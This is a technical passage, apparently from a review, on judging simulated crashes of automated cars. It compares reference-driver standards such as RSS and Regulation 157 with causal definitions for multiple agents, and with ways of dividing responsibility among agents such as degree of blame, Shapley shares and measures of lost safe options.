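| CARS, German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

All three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the CARS collisions in city traffic, and all three crashed in 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, the verdict depends on which driver the tester chose. No reference driver is consistently the most demanding. RSS avoided the most CARS collisions, but CC-JP avoided more than twice as many of the Bezier-CAT collisions as RSS.

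The rival programs, which generate collisions in other ways, differ partly because they make the other car move unrealistically. The peak acceleration of Bezier-CAT's adversary averaged almost 29 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity, compared with 2.3 m/s² for CARS. We can hardly expect a reference driver to avoid a car that moves in ways no real car can. The comparison with SafeSim is less certain, because its 44.8% represents only 13 of about 29 collisions.

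These percentages describe the generated collisions, not the safety of the tested planner. A collision is stronger evidence against the planner the less braking the reference driver needed to avoid it. Of the CARS collisions that the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided, 36% required only comfortable braking, while 7% came close to requiring an emergency stop.

Xiao and colleagues argue that 88.7% is a lower bound on the share of avoidable collisions, because any collision a driver can avoid by braking alone is avoidable, and allowing steering could only increase the share. The argument is sound for what is physically possible, as long as the reference driver stays within a real car's limits. But a careful human might not have avoided 88.7% of the collisions, since the Fuzzy Safety Model tends to brake earlier than people do.

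The calculation of the reference driver's speed also weakens the argument. It takes the tested car's recorded speed at each moment and subtracts the speed that the reference driver has lost by braking. If the tested car also braked, its recorded speed already reflects that, so the calculation adds the two decelerations together. In the running example, the reference driver would brake at 6 m/s² from 0.75 s and at 12 m/s² from 1.5 s, when S starts braking. It would then need only 14.6 m to avoid B, not 15.8 m. The problem disappears if the reference driver starts from S's speed at one chosen moment and its speed depends only on its own actions from then on.

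Xiao and colleagues acknowledge three other limits:

- The reference drivers can brake but not steer.
- Only one adversary is active at a time.
- All the agents are vehicles, so the results do not cover pedestrians or cyclists.

The first limit probably explains part of the lower figures at the roundabout, where vehicles approach from the side and braking helps less. On a straight road, it can also excuse crashes that a driver could have avoided by steering. If B stops dead across S's lane 35 m ahead, a reference driver that can only brake needs 48 m to stop, including the distance travelled while reacting, and crashes. Under the earlier assumptions about steering, a driver that could swerve into a free lane would need only 33 m.

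### Replacing a part with its specification

A reference driver can show that S drove worse than it should have, but not which part of S failed. To find the faulty part, a tester can use Aryan and colleagues' method, described earlier, of replacing parts with ones that meet their specifications. A set of parts is a cause only if replacing it prevents the failure and no smaller set of replacements would be enough.

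In one of their examples, a speedometer and a radar each read 20 instead of 10. A controller multiplies the two readings to set the braking force, adds 10 as it should, and adds another 10 by mistake. The resulting force is 420, and the brakes cannot tolerate a force of 250 or more. Correcting either sensor reduces the force to 220, so each sensor is a cause. Correcting only the controller reduces it to 410, so the controller is not a cause, although it is faulty.

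When a specification allows a range of values, as many do, Aryan and colleagues replace a faulty value with the nearest permitted one, which favours the supplier. Suppose S's specification requires it to start braking within 1 s. S took 1.5 s, so the tester changes the delay to 1 s. S then needs 18.3 m and avoids the 20 m cut-in, which makes the delay a cause of the crash. If the specification allowed 1.2 s, S would need 20.3 m and would still crash, so the delay would not be a cause even though S had broken its specification.

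When B cuts in 5 m ahead, S crashes even if all its parts meet their specifications, so every part receives zero liability. The same happens at 12 m if failure means any collision. But the tester can instead define failure as, for example, an impact at more than 8 m/s. Suppose the specification requires S to react within 0.75 s. Correcting the delay then lowers the impact speed at 12 m from 10 to 6.8 m/s, so the crash no longer counts as a failure. Under this definition, the delay is a cause of the severe impact, and the test captures the difference in harm that the yes-or-no test missed.

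Comparing parts with their specifications can miss flaws in the specifications themselves. Aryan and colleagues prove that a part that meets its specification can never belong to a cause. If the specification had allowed S 1.5 s to react, its delay could not be a cause of any of these crashes. That may be right for a contract between a manufacturer and a supplier, because the supplier delivered what it promised, but a safety test should also reveal that the specification was inadequate. Aryan and colleagues leave such design flaws to future work. Until then, a tester could use a reference driver to decide whether the crash counts against S, and specifications to find the faulty part.

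### A human standard for a machine

S may have sensors that look in every direction and never tire, so a human reference driver could be too lenient. Regulation 157 acknowledges this. Its annex expects that automated systems will be able to prevent some of the crashes that humans cannot. The main text also has a stricter rule for cut-ins. If B keeps a steady, lower speed, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than:

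w / (2 × 6) + 0.35 s

Here w is again the closing speed in m/s. The regulation defines this time at the moment when B's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, and B's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before that. At 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 s, or 11.8 m. If B meets these conditions and is 12 m ahead at that moment, S has to avoid a collision, although the reference driver that reacts in 0.75 s would crash.

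The verdict on S therefore depends on whether the tester compares it with a person or with a good machine. At 6 m/s², the physical limit is 8.3 m, the regulation's rule for machines gives 11.8 m and the human reference driver needs 15.8 m. The human standard is the right one for a claim that S is at least as safe as a careful human. The stricter machine rule is more useful for finding defects, because it flags crashes that current technology should prevent. The tester can easily apply both standards to each crash.

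A reference driver can also be too demanding if it gets exact positions and speeds from the simulator. It might brake for a stationary car that a lorry hides from S. Regulation 157 addresses this problem for cases where the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. Neither model may start its reaction until the centre of the departing car is more than 0.375 m from the middle of the lane. A tester needs similar rules for other hidden objects, or S will fail for not reacting to objects it could not see.

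### Careless driving before the cut-in

In the tests of CARS, the reference driver follows S's recorded path at S's recorded speed until it brakes, so it repeats any mistakes S made before then. The faster S drives, the more of its crashes count as unavoidable. Suppose the speed limit is 18 m/s, S is driving at 25 m/s, and B cuts in 20 m ahead at 10 m/s. At S's speed, the reference driver needs 11.3 m to react and 18.8 m to slow down, or 30 m in all. It crashes too, so S's crash counts as unavoidable. At 18 m/s, it would have needed only 11.3 m in total and avoided the crash.

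S can also be careless without breaking the speed limit. Suppose B signals for 3 s before it cuts in 12 m ahead, and S ignores the signal. A careful driver might ease off at 1 m/s² when B's indicator comes on. After 3 s, this driver would be 4.5 m further back than S and approaching B at 7 m/s instead of 10 m/s. The gap would be 16.5 m, and a driver with a 0.75 s reaction time would need only 9.3 m to avoid a collision. Neither model in Regulation 157 responds to indicators, but the regulation does require anticipatory behaviour towards cars that cut in, so a tester has to check for it separately.

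Correcting S's speed while keeping the gap at 20 m solves the first problem. Solving the second requires the reference driver to take over earlier, at the latest when B starts to signal. But the earlier it takes over, the more its position differs from S's by the time B changes lanes, and the harder it is to justify repeating B's recorded path. B might have timed the lane change based on where S was, and a real driver might have moved over sooner if S had left more room.

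## What if the agents react to one another?

In a counterfactual run, the tester can keep B "frozen", as a replayed agent, or let it react to what S now does.

The choice can reverse a verdict. Suppose the tester checks whether S's position mattered in the 20 m cut-in by moving S 5 m forward or back, without changing its 1.5 s delay or its braking. The answer depends on why B changed lanes. A cautious B checks its mirror at a fixed time and moves over only if S is at least 18 m behind. An aggressive B waits until S is exactly 20 m behind, then moves over.

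| Gap between S and B at the time of the original lane change | Frozen B | Cautious B | Aggressive B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Crash | No crash | Crash |
| 20 m (what happened) | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| 25 m | No crash | No crash | Crash |

S needs 23.3 m to react and slow down, so an extra 5 m prevents the crash if B is frozen. With the cautious B, being 5 m closer would also have prevented the crash, because B would have stayed in its lane if S had not left a gap. Leaving the gap was therefore a but-for cause of the crash, though hardly anyone would call it bad driving. With the aggressive B, neither change prevents the crash, since B cuts in half a second earlier or later.

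Changes that S makes after the cut-in cause less trouble. B has already moved over by then, so only its later behaviour can differ.

### Actions, policies and goals

A policy is a rule that determines an agent's actions from what it knows. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made before agents choose their policies from those made afterwards. As *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains, agents who know about an intervention in advance may adapt their policies to it. If the intervention comes later, they keep their policies, even ones that no longer make sense. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to interventions that only some agents know about.

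The tester can therefore hold B's actions, B's policy or only B's goal fixed. If the aggressive B keeps its actions, it moves over at the same moment as before. If it keeps its policy, it still waits until S is 20 m behind. If it keeps only its goal of causing a crash, it may learn a different attack, as happens when testers retrain an adversary against each new version of S. Retraining is a good way to find the remaining weaknesses in S, but it does not explain the recorded crash, because B had no chance to prepare for a different S in that crash. For actual causation, the tester therefore has to choose between fixing B's actions and fixing its policy.

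*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a program that explains an automated car's decisions to its passengers using simulations in which the other vehicles can respond. In one example, another vehicle cuts in and slows down, and the automated car changes lanes. CEMA rolls the scene back to before the lane change and simulates all the vehicles forward many times. It then ranks possible causes by how strongly each is associated with the lane change across these runs. CEMA doesn't use a fixed structural causal model because one that covered all the influences in traffic could become too large and need frequent recalculation. Because each run has new random draws, the ranking shows what tends to lead to such a lane change from that starting point, which is not quite the same as what caused this one.

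### The assassin and the bodyguard

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, keep the structural equations and write each agent's policy as one of them. Time passes in steps, and each agent observes only part of the situation. Its information state is whatever it bases its decisions on, such as its latest observation and some memory of earlier ones. Four kinds of equation connect the steps:

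- The situation now depends on the previous situation and on what all the agents just did.
- An agent's observation depends on the situation now.
- Its information state depends on its previous information state, its last action and its new observation.
- Its action depends on its information state.

Each equation can also have a random draw, which stays the same in a counterfactual run. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the equations and draws are known, because different equations can fit the same probabilities but give different counterfactual outcomes. They use two examples to show where existing definitions go wrong.

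In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water, and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action does not save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. The victim survives only if both actions are set to "do not poison". Under the but-for test, the cause of death is therefore the combination of poisoning the water and later *not* poisoning it. Counting the second action as part of the cause is odd. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this by holding the second action at its actual value, which makes the first poisoning a cause by itself.

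In the other example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we move the antidote to the wine and hold the assassin's action fixed, the victim survives. The bodyguard's choice is therefore a cause of death under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions. Yet the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. The but-for test counts only the assassin's action as a cause, which is more sensible here.

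Ranking worlds by how normal they are does not solve the problem. Given the assassin's intentions, a world in which poison and antidote end up in the same drink is less normal than the actual one. If we exclude such worlds, the bodyguard's choice is no longer a cause, but neither is the poisoning.

A car has the same problem as the bodyguard when an adversary adapts to it. Suppose B is driving slowly in the middle of three lanes, and S has to pass on the left or the right. B watches which side S picks and swerves into that lane 5 m ahead of S, too close for S to stop. S picks the left lane and crashes. If the tester freezes B's swerve to the left and sends S to the right, there is no crash, so S's choice of lane looks like a cause. If the tester lets B respond, B swerves to the right and S still crashes. A tester who used only the frozen run might advise S's developers to prefer the right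 lane, which wouldn't prevent a crash with this B.

This assumes that S had to pass. If S could also have stayed behind B, and B would then have left it alone, its decision to overtake would be a but-for cause of the crash.

### A definition based on what each agent knew

Triantafyllou and colleagues draw one requirement from each example:

- **Counterfactual eligibility:** An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information state at that moment in the counterfactual run. The assassin's second action fails this requirement, because without the first poisoning the assassin would have found clean water.
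- **Minimality of cause and contingency:** No smaller selection from the cause and its contingency may also yield a cause. The bodyguard's choice fails this requirement, because it needs the assassin's action as a contingency, and changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

Their definition meets both requirements by starting from a but-for cause and dividing its actions into two groups. Let X be a set of actions with actual values x, and let W be another set, possibly empty, with actual values w. X = x is an actual cause of the outcome under the contingency W = w′ if three conditions hold:

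1. Together, X = x and W = w are a but-for cause. Setting X to some x′ and W to w′ prevents the outcome, and no smaller set of these actions would be enough.
2. For every action in X, the agent has the same information state in this counterfactual run as it had in the actual run.
3. For every action in W, the agent has a different information state.

Unlike in the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the values in w′ need not be the actual ones. The assassin's two actions together form a but-for cause. The first goes into X because nothing had changed by then, and the second goes into W, so the first poisoning is the cause. In the three-lane example, changing B's swerve is enough to prevent the crash, so B's swerve is the cause and S's choice of lane is not. In the original 20 m cut-in, S would have seen the same cut-in and could have prevented the crash by reacting sooner. S's delay therefore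 remains a cause if the model treats it as a single decision.

The new definition does worse when S hits the pedestrian just before B would have. Triantafyllou and colleagues allow only actions as contingencies. If S and B decide at the same moment whether to brake, both decisions must change to save the pedestrian, so both are part of the cause, even though B hit nobody. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition could clear B earlier because it allowed the tester to hold fixed whom B hit, which is not an action. Before running any counterfactuals, Du and Chen discard every command whose effect never reached the accident, and a check of this kind would clear B.

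### How much the definitions disagree

To see how often the older definitions break the two requirements, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a card game for two teams of two. Each player starts with cards numbered from 1 to N. In each round, the players see a prize card and choose a card at the same time, and the team with the higher total wins the value of the prize. The players on one team followed fixed rules, and the researchers looked for the actions that caused that team not to win. They treated the opponents, who played partly at random, as part of the environment. They simulated 50 games that the fixed-rule team lost or drew for each N from 4 to 8, for a total of 250.

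With six cards each, the pair made 12 choices per game. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition treated two or more choices as part of a cause when they belonged in a contingency, and the but-for test did so for three or more. Causes under the but-for test always satisfy the minimality requirement, but typically at least four of the 13 or more Halpern–Pearl causes per game violated it.

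The researchers then corrected the lists of causes and recalculated each player's degree of responsibility. The largest change in a single game, adding both players' changes together, ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the method of calculation. The total can exceed 100% because it covers two players. With Chockler and Halpern's method, correcting for minimality changed the degrees in only one of the 250 games.

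The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, but not that the new definition is right, because the researchers counted violations of requirements they had proposed themselves. They also tried every combination of up to four changed actions, which would take far too long in traffic, and they assumed that the tester knows every agent's policy and every random draw. A tester who controls the simulated cars is more likely to know these things than someone investigating a crash on a real road.

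### Effects that pass through another driver

Even if B responds, the tester may want to know how much of the difference came from S. Suppose B speeds up at 2 m/s², starting 0.7 s after S begins to brake behind it. In the original crash, S hits B 0.6 s after starting to brake, so B has no time to respond. If S had braked after 1.2 s instead of 1.5 s, B would have had time. The table shows the speed at which S hits B.

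| | B keeps its speed | B speeds up as it would if S braked after 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| **S brakes after 1.5 s** | 6.3 m/s | 5.8 m/s |
| **S brakes after 1.2 s** | 2.0 m/s | No collision |

A delay of 1.2 s is still too long to prevent the crash if B's actions are held fixed. If B can react, the crash doesn't happen, so S's delay becomes a but-for cause, but only because B would have helped prevent the crash.

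*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) measures the part of an effect that passes through chosen agents. It compares three worlds. The first is the original crash. In the second, S brakes after 1.2 s and everyone responds. In the third, S brakes after 1.5 s, as it did in the crash, but B speeds up as it would have in the second world. The difference between the third world and the original crash, here about 0.5 m/s, is the effect that passes through B.

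Their main example is a simulated hospital where an AI system recommends sepsis treatments and a clinician can override them. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because it was better, or because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. For treatments that failed, the researchers selected alternative recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. At one fairly high level of trust in the AI, close to 40% of these alternatives had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician's behaviour. Blaming the AI's recommendation for the whole difference would have hidden the clinician's part in it.

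In the table, the effect through B and the effect with B frozen do not add up to the total effect. Speeding up B alone lowers the impact speed by 0.5 m/s and braking sooner alone lowers it by 4.3 m/s, but together they lower it by 6.3 m/s. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) make the parts add up by measuring the remaining effect after the agents have responded. With B already speeding up, braking sooner lowers the impact speed by another 5.8 m/s, which brings the total to 6.3 m/s.

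They apply this to a simulated patient who would have had an 82% chance of successful treatment if the clinician had overridden the AI at one step. About 46% of the effect would have come from how the AI and the clinician acted afterwards, and 54% from changes in the patient's condition. The researchers suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses should receive only 73.5% of the blame. Similarly, if S could not have known that B would speed up, it may deserve less blame for braking late than the responsive run suggests.

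### Moves made at the same moment

In some accounts of causation, only one agent acts at a time, which does not suit traffic. Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, lets all the agents move together at each step. To find which moves mattered, Karimian replaces some of them with "wait", which has no effect, and looks for the smallest sets of remaining moves that still produce the outcome. In the main example, Suzy needs two throws to break a bottle and Billy needs one. Suzy throws her second stone at the same step as Billy throws his only one, so there are two separate chains of causes, one with only Suzy's moves and one with only Billy's.

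If S and B hit a motorcycle at the same moment, each impact would likewise be a cause in its own chain, not merely part of a joint cause. But Karimian keeps all later moves as they were, so the other agents can't react to a change. In the three-lane example, S's choice of the left lane would count as an indirect cause because it allowed B's swerve to cause a crash.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, neither freeze the other agents nor let them respond as they normally would. They fix the strategies of some agents and assume that the rest do whatever makes the outcome least likely. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. Car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. The probability of a crash is then:

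- 1 if neither car brakes;
- 0.6 if car 1 drives on and car 2 does its best to stop;
- 0.2 if car 2 drives on and car 1 does its best to stop;
- 0.12 if both do their best.

From these figures, Mu and Najib calculate a degree of responsibility of 0.64 for car 1 and 0.24 for car 2. Car 1 bears more because it had the better chance of stopping.

This method handles the adapting adversary well because it fixes B's whole strategy, not just the swerve to the left. B's strategy guarantees a crash whichever lane S picks, so B gets a degree of 1. S gets a degree of 0 because its choice doesn't guarantee a crash, since a cooperative B would have stayed in the middle.

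Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, build such games from structural causal models. Each move is an intervention on an agent's variable, and they use the Halpern–Pearl framework to work out its effects.

### Should the other agents be frozen?

Freezing has practical advantages. The tester needs only the log, not a model of how B makes decisions, and two testers who make the same change to S in the same log will get the same result. Freezing also prevents B's helpful reactions from affecting the verdict on S. In the table of impact speeds, a delay of 1.2 s looks safe only because B speeds up.

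Freezing the other agents' behavior also keeps a determined adversary from masking S's mistakes. Suppose S runs a red light and B hits it from the side, but B would have rammed S from behind if S had stopped. If B can react, S crashes either way, so running the light doesn't count as a cause under the but-for test. The better the adversary, the more of S's errors the test would miss. If B is frozen on its path across the junction, stopping at the light prevents the crash, so running it counts as a cause.

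The argument against freezing is that it can produce events that would never have happened. The three-lane example shows that it can implicate S in a crash S had no control over. It can also wrongly clear S. With the aggressive B, keeping 5 m further back appears to prevent the crash in the frozen run. S's developers might adopt that change and consider the problem solved, although B would still cause the crash half a second later.

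S can still be blamed unfairly even if B is allowed to respond. B could be programmed to attack only if S signals. A proper signal would then be a but-for cause of the crash, like the innocent message in Du and Chen's example. Du and Chen guard against this by checking separately whether an agent breached a duty. They prove that, under their assumptions, their method never finds an agent culpable if it followed the rules.

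The definition by Triantafyllou and colleagues lies between the two extremes. In the red-light case, preventing the crash requires both that S stops and that B does not ram it afterwards. B would have decided to ram S only after seeing it stop, so the definition puts that decision in the contingency and counts running the light as a cause. In the three-lane case, changing B's swerve is enough to prevent the crash, so S's choice of lane is not a cause. But the red-light verdict depends on the model having separate variables for B's side impact and its later attack from behind. If a single variable covered whatever attack B made, changing that variable alone would prevent the crash, and S's running the light would no longer be a cause.

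A tester can run both versions, since the second takes only one more simulation. If both give the same verdict, B's reactions don't affect it. Otherwise, the tester should find out what B responded to. If B copies S's choice of lane, S has no safe option. But running a red light is still unacceptable for S even if B had a second attack ready.

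## Can responsibility be divided among the agents?

S's delay and B's lane change both caused the crash in the 20 m cut-in. Most crashes in a large test run will have more than one cause, so a list of causes may be of little help in deciding which crashes to examine first, or whether a new version of S contributes less to them than the old one. Assigning each agent a share of responsibility could help with both decisions.

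### Counting the changes needed

The simplest measure is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which *Responsibility and Blame* derives from the original Halpern–Pearl definition. A cause that needs k other changes before the outcome depends on it has degree 1/(k + 1), and anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

When S and B hit a motorcycle at once, each impact has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the outcome depends on one impact only if the other is removed. When S hits a pedestrian just before B would have, S's driving on has a degree of 1 if one may hold fixed that B misses. Chockler and Halpern note that one might rule out this contingency as unrealistic. One would then have to suppose that B braked, which would lower S's degree to 1/2 and leave B's at 0.

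The degree of responsibility also depends on how the tester divides behaviour into variables. Suppose B stops abruptly 30 m ahead of S, and S can avoid the crash only by both reacting sooner and steering. If the tester treats these as two variables, each has a degree of 1/2, whereas a single variable covering S's whole response has a degree of 1.

Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and shows a similar problem with block votes. One voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both back the winner. If the first voter can split the block, the second has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a single change (a 500–500 split) would make the lone vote decisive. He mentions alternatives such as using 1/2ᵏ, weighting the variables, or counting how many of the possible changes would make an action decisive. Experiments suggest that people consider both the number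 of changes needed and the number of ways to make them.

### Averaging over what the agent believed

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as its average over the situations that the agent considered possible before acting:

blame = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

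Suppose that B signals before the 20 m cut-in and S does not ease off. If S had eased off at 1 m/s² during the 3 s of signalling, it would have avoided the crash even with its slow reaction. Not easing off therefore has a degree of 1 if B moves over, and 0 if B stays in its lane and nothing happens. If 70% of drivers who signal like this move over, S's degree of blame is 0.7. If B had given no signal, and only 10% of such drivers move over, it would be 0.1. (Both percentages are invented.)

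The degree of blame also depends on whose probabilities the tester uses. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a doctor gives a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know about this side effect, the degree of blame is 0 by the doctor's own beliefs but high by those of a doctor who had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. For S, the equivalent of a belief might be the probability that its prediction software assigned to a lane change. If that software ignored indicators and put the probability at 1%, S would receive little blame by its own beliefs because of the very defect that the test should find. A safety test should therefore use the probabilities that a competent system would have predicted.

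### Blaming a group

Averaging over each agent's beliefs can leave every member of a group with almost no blame for harm the group clearly caused. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that restraint would be pointless, and overfishes too, so the fish die out. Each gets almost no blame because each believed that their own choice made almost no difference.

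Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate blame for the group first, relative to some alternative that it could have coordinated:

group blame = d × (N − c) / N

Here d is how much less likely the outcome would have been under the alternative, c is the extra cost of bringing about that alternative, and N sets how much costs matter. If c is negative, it counts as 0. The group's blame is the highest value among the feasible alternatives. Fishermen who share no language would find coordination very costly and get little blame, while fishermen who could easily have agreed on fines would get a lot. Drivers are closer to the first case, since they can coordinate only through things like indicators, brake lights and shared rules.

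### The Shapley value

To divide the group's blame, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation. It needs a number v for every possible group of agents, including the empty group and the group of everyone. Imagine the agents joining a group one at a time, and record how much v rises when each one joins. An agent's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join. With n agents, the formula is:

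share of agent i = sum over all groups J without i of [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J with i) − v(J) ]

|J| is the number of agents in J, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of J join before i.

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only method that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Renaming the agents must not change their shares. If an agent contributes at least as much to every group in one case as in a second case, its share in the first case must be at least as large as in the second.

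### Two cars on snow

Mu and Najib use Shapley values to assign the two cars at the snowy junction degrees of responsibility of 0.64 and 0.24. If the cars had braked, car 1 would have stopped with probability 0.8 and car 2 with probability 0.4.

Here v is the probability of a crash when the cars in the group drive on, as they actually did, and the others do their best to stop. It is 1 for the group of both cars, 0.6 for car 1 alone, 0.2 for car 2 alone and 0.12 for the empty group, where both cars do their best to stop.

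| Order of joining | Car 1 adds | Car 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, then car 2 | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
| Car 2, then car 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The shares add up to 0.88, not 1, because the risk of a crash would have been 0.12 even if both had braked. Mu and Najib call 0.88 the attributable value, the most responsibility that can be shared out.

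These figures describe the two decisions rather than any particular crash. A simulator that records its random draws can also show whether each car would have stopped, which gives four cases:

| If both had braked | Probability | Car 1's share | Car 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would have stopped | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only car 1 would have stopped | 0.48 | 1 | 0 |
| Only car 2 would have stopped | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
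| Neither would have stopped | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting these shares by their probabilities gives 0.64 and 0.24 again. In the third case, car 1's decision not to brake made no difference to the crash, yet its share before the draws are known is still 0.64. A tester should use the average to judge the decision and the row that applies to find out what caused this crash.

The same method can be applied to the earlier crashes between S and B, where nothing is random:

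| Crash | Degrees of responsibility (S, B) | Shapley shares (S, B) |
|---|---|---|
| B cuts in 20 m ahead | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| B cuts in 5 m ahead and S can only brake | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| S and B hit a motorcycle at once | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| S hits a pedestrian whom B would have hit | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The last row shows a weakness of Shapley shares based only on whether the accident happens. The pedestrian is safe only if both cars brake, so the two cars get equal shares even though B hit nobody. The degree of responsibility avoids this because the Halpern–Pearl definition accounts for which car made contact.

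### Three US crash types on a coarse grid

In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three types of crash from an NHTSA report in the driving simulator CARLA and tried Shapley shares on them. They used the 10 s before each crash and divided the road into cells one vehicle long and one lane wide. At each step, a vehicle could move straight ahead, forward left or forward right, or stop, and every move succeeded.

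One method goes back to each step of the recording in turn. At that step, some of the vehicles take the safest available action while the others repeat what they did. From the next step on, all the vehicles act as safely as possible. The method adds up the resulting crash probabilities over all the steps and calculates how much each vehicle could have reduced the total. It then scales these amounts to sum to 1, which gives the vehicles' shares of responsibility.

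| Crash | Shares | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One of two cars driving side by side hits a stationary pedestrian | 1 for that car, 0 for the other | 3.0 s |
| A car making a U-turn collides with an oncoming motorcycle, with an SUV nearby | 0.5 for the car, 0.5 for the motorcycle, 0 for the SUV | 88.5 s |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into a truck | 1 for the SUV, 0 for the truck | 1.6 s |

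The results are plausible, but much of them follows from how the model was set up. The truck gets 0 because it could only cruise in its lane. If it could have slowed down, it might have received a share too. A vehicle's state is just the cell it occupies, so it has no speed and can stop at once. S could therefore stop even when B cuts in 5 m ahead, so we could not use such a model to excuse S. Because everyone drives safely after the step under examination, an early mistake, such as approaching too fast, counts only if nobody could correct it later.

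The experiment therefore shows that the calculation works on small cases. Niu and colleagues had no independent verdicts to compare the shares with, so they could not test whether the shares are accurate.

### Measuring lost options

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, avoid the grid of locations and do not need a crash at all. They measure how far one agent reduces the options of another. An agent's options are all the accelerations, in any direction, that it could keep up for a short time without hitting anything. For the effect of agent i on agent j, the formula is:

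reduction = (V′ − V) / V′

V is the size of j's set of safe options given what i actually did, and V′ is the size it would have been if i had made its expected move. The result is limited to between −1 and 1. It is positive if i left j with fewer safe options than the expected move would have, and negative if i left j with more.

In a simplified version of the cut-in, S can only change speed, with options ranging from accelerating at 2 m/s² to braking at 8 m/s². This range of 10 m/s² is all safe if B stays in its lane. If B cuts in 20 m ahead, S must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, which leaves a range of 5.5 m/s², a proportional reduction of 0.45. The reduction is about 0.62 at 12 m, and 1 at 5 m, where S would have to brake at 10 m/s². Unlike the shares above, this measure can distinguish between cut-ins of different severity.

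Measuring how much each agent reduces the other's options gives a separate division of responsibility for each party. In one example, an agent accelerates towards a slower one in front, which brakes lightly, and they collide. The rear agent reduces the front agent's options by 0.5, and the front agent reduces the rear agent's by 0.2. George and colleagues conclude that the two are equally responsible for the front agent's collision, but that the rear agent is mainly responsible for the rear agent's. They suggest using such figures to divide the cost of damage to each vehicle.

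However, S's score depends largely on which move is expected of it, because an agent that makes its expected move always scores 0. In most of George and colleagues' examples, the expected move is to continue at the same speed in the same direction. By this standard, S could drive straight into B without braking and bear no responsibility for B's collision. They recognise that the choice of expected move matters and propose alternatives, including the response that RSS requires. The measure would then depend on the same kind of standard as a reference driver.

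The measure fails when two agents each remove all of a third agent's options. If S and B both accelerate towards a stationary motorcycle between them, each scores 0, because the motorcycle would have had no safe option even if only one of them had accelerated. The current version also treats agents as points that can accelerate in any direction, which suits pedestrians better than cars, and it ignores how the agents got into the situation.

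*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides credit for an outcome among one agent's successive actions by replacing some of them with default ones, so its results similarly depend on the choice of default. One possible default is a random action. For a car on a motorway, random steering would make almost any real action look good, so a tester would need a more sensible default.

### When better driving earns a larger share

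If car 2 in the snow example had perfect brakes, its share would rise from 0.24 to 0.6, and car 1's would fall from 0.64 to 0.4. Mu and Najib intend this result, because an agent that could have prevented a crash and did not try seems more responsible than one that could have done little. Friedenberg and Halpern get a similar result for a seven-member committee that fails to pass a bill. A member whose cost of switching her vote was 500 gets a blame of 0.120, compared with 0.073 for a member whose cost was 2,000.

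That is reasonable when judging people, but it makes shares of responsibility a poor way to compare cars. If a manufacturer improves its cars' brakes without changing when the cars use them, its share of responsibility for the same crashes could go up.

A more serious problem is that a car's share can rise when it starts to drive more safely. Suppose S drives in the middle of its lane and crashes with this B in 10% of runs, but would never crash with a careful B. S then moves to the edge of the lane, close to parked cars. It now crashes in only 8% of runs with this B, but would crash in 6% even with a careful B, because of opening doors. With the best possible driving, S would crash in 4% of runs with this B and never with a careful one. These invented figures give the following shares:

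- Middle of the lane: ½ × (10 − 4) + ½ × (0 − 0) = 3 percentage points
- Edge of the lane: ½ × (8 − 4) + ½ × (6 − 0) = 5 percentage points

S has fewer crashes but a larger share of the responsibility. If developers trained S to reduce its share, it would move back to the middle and crash more often.

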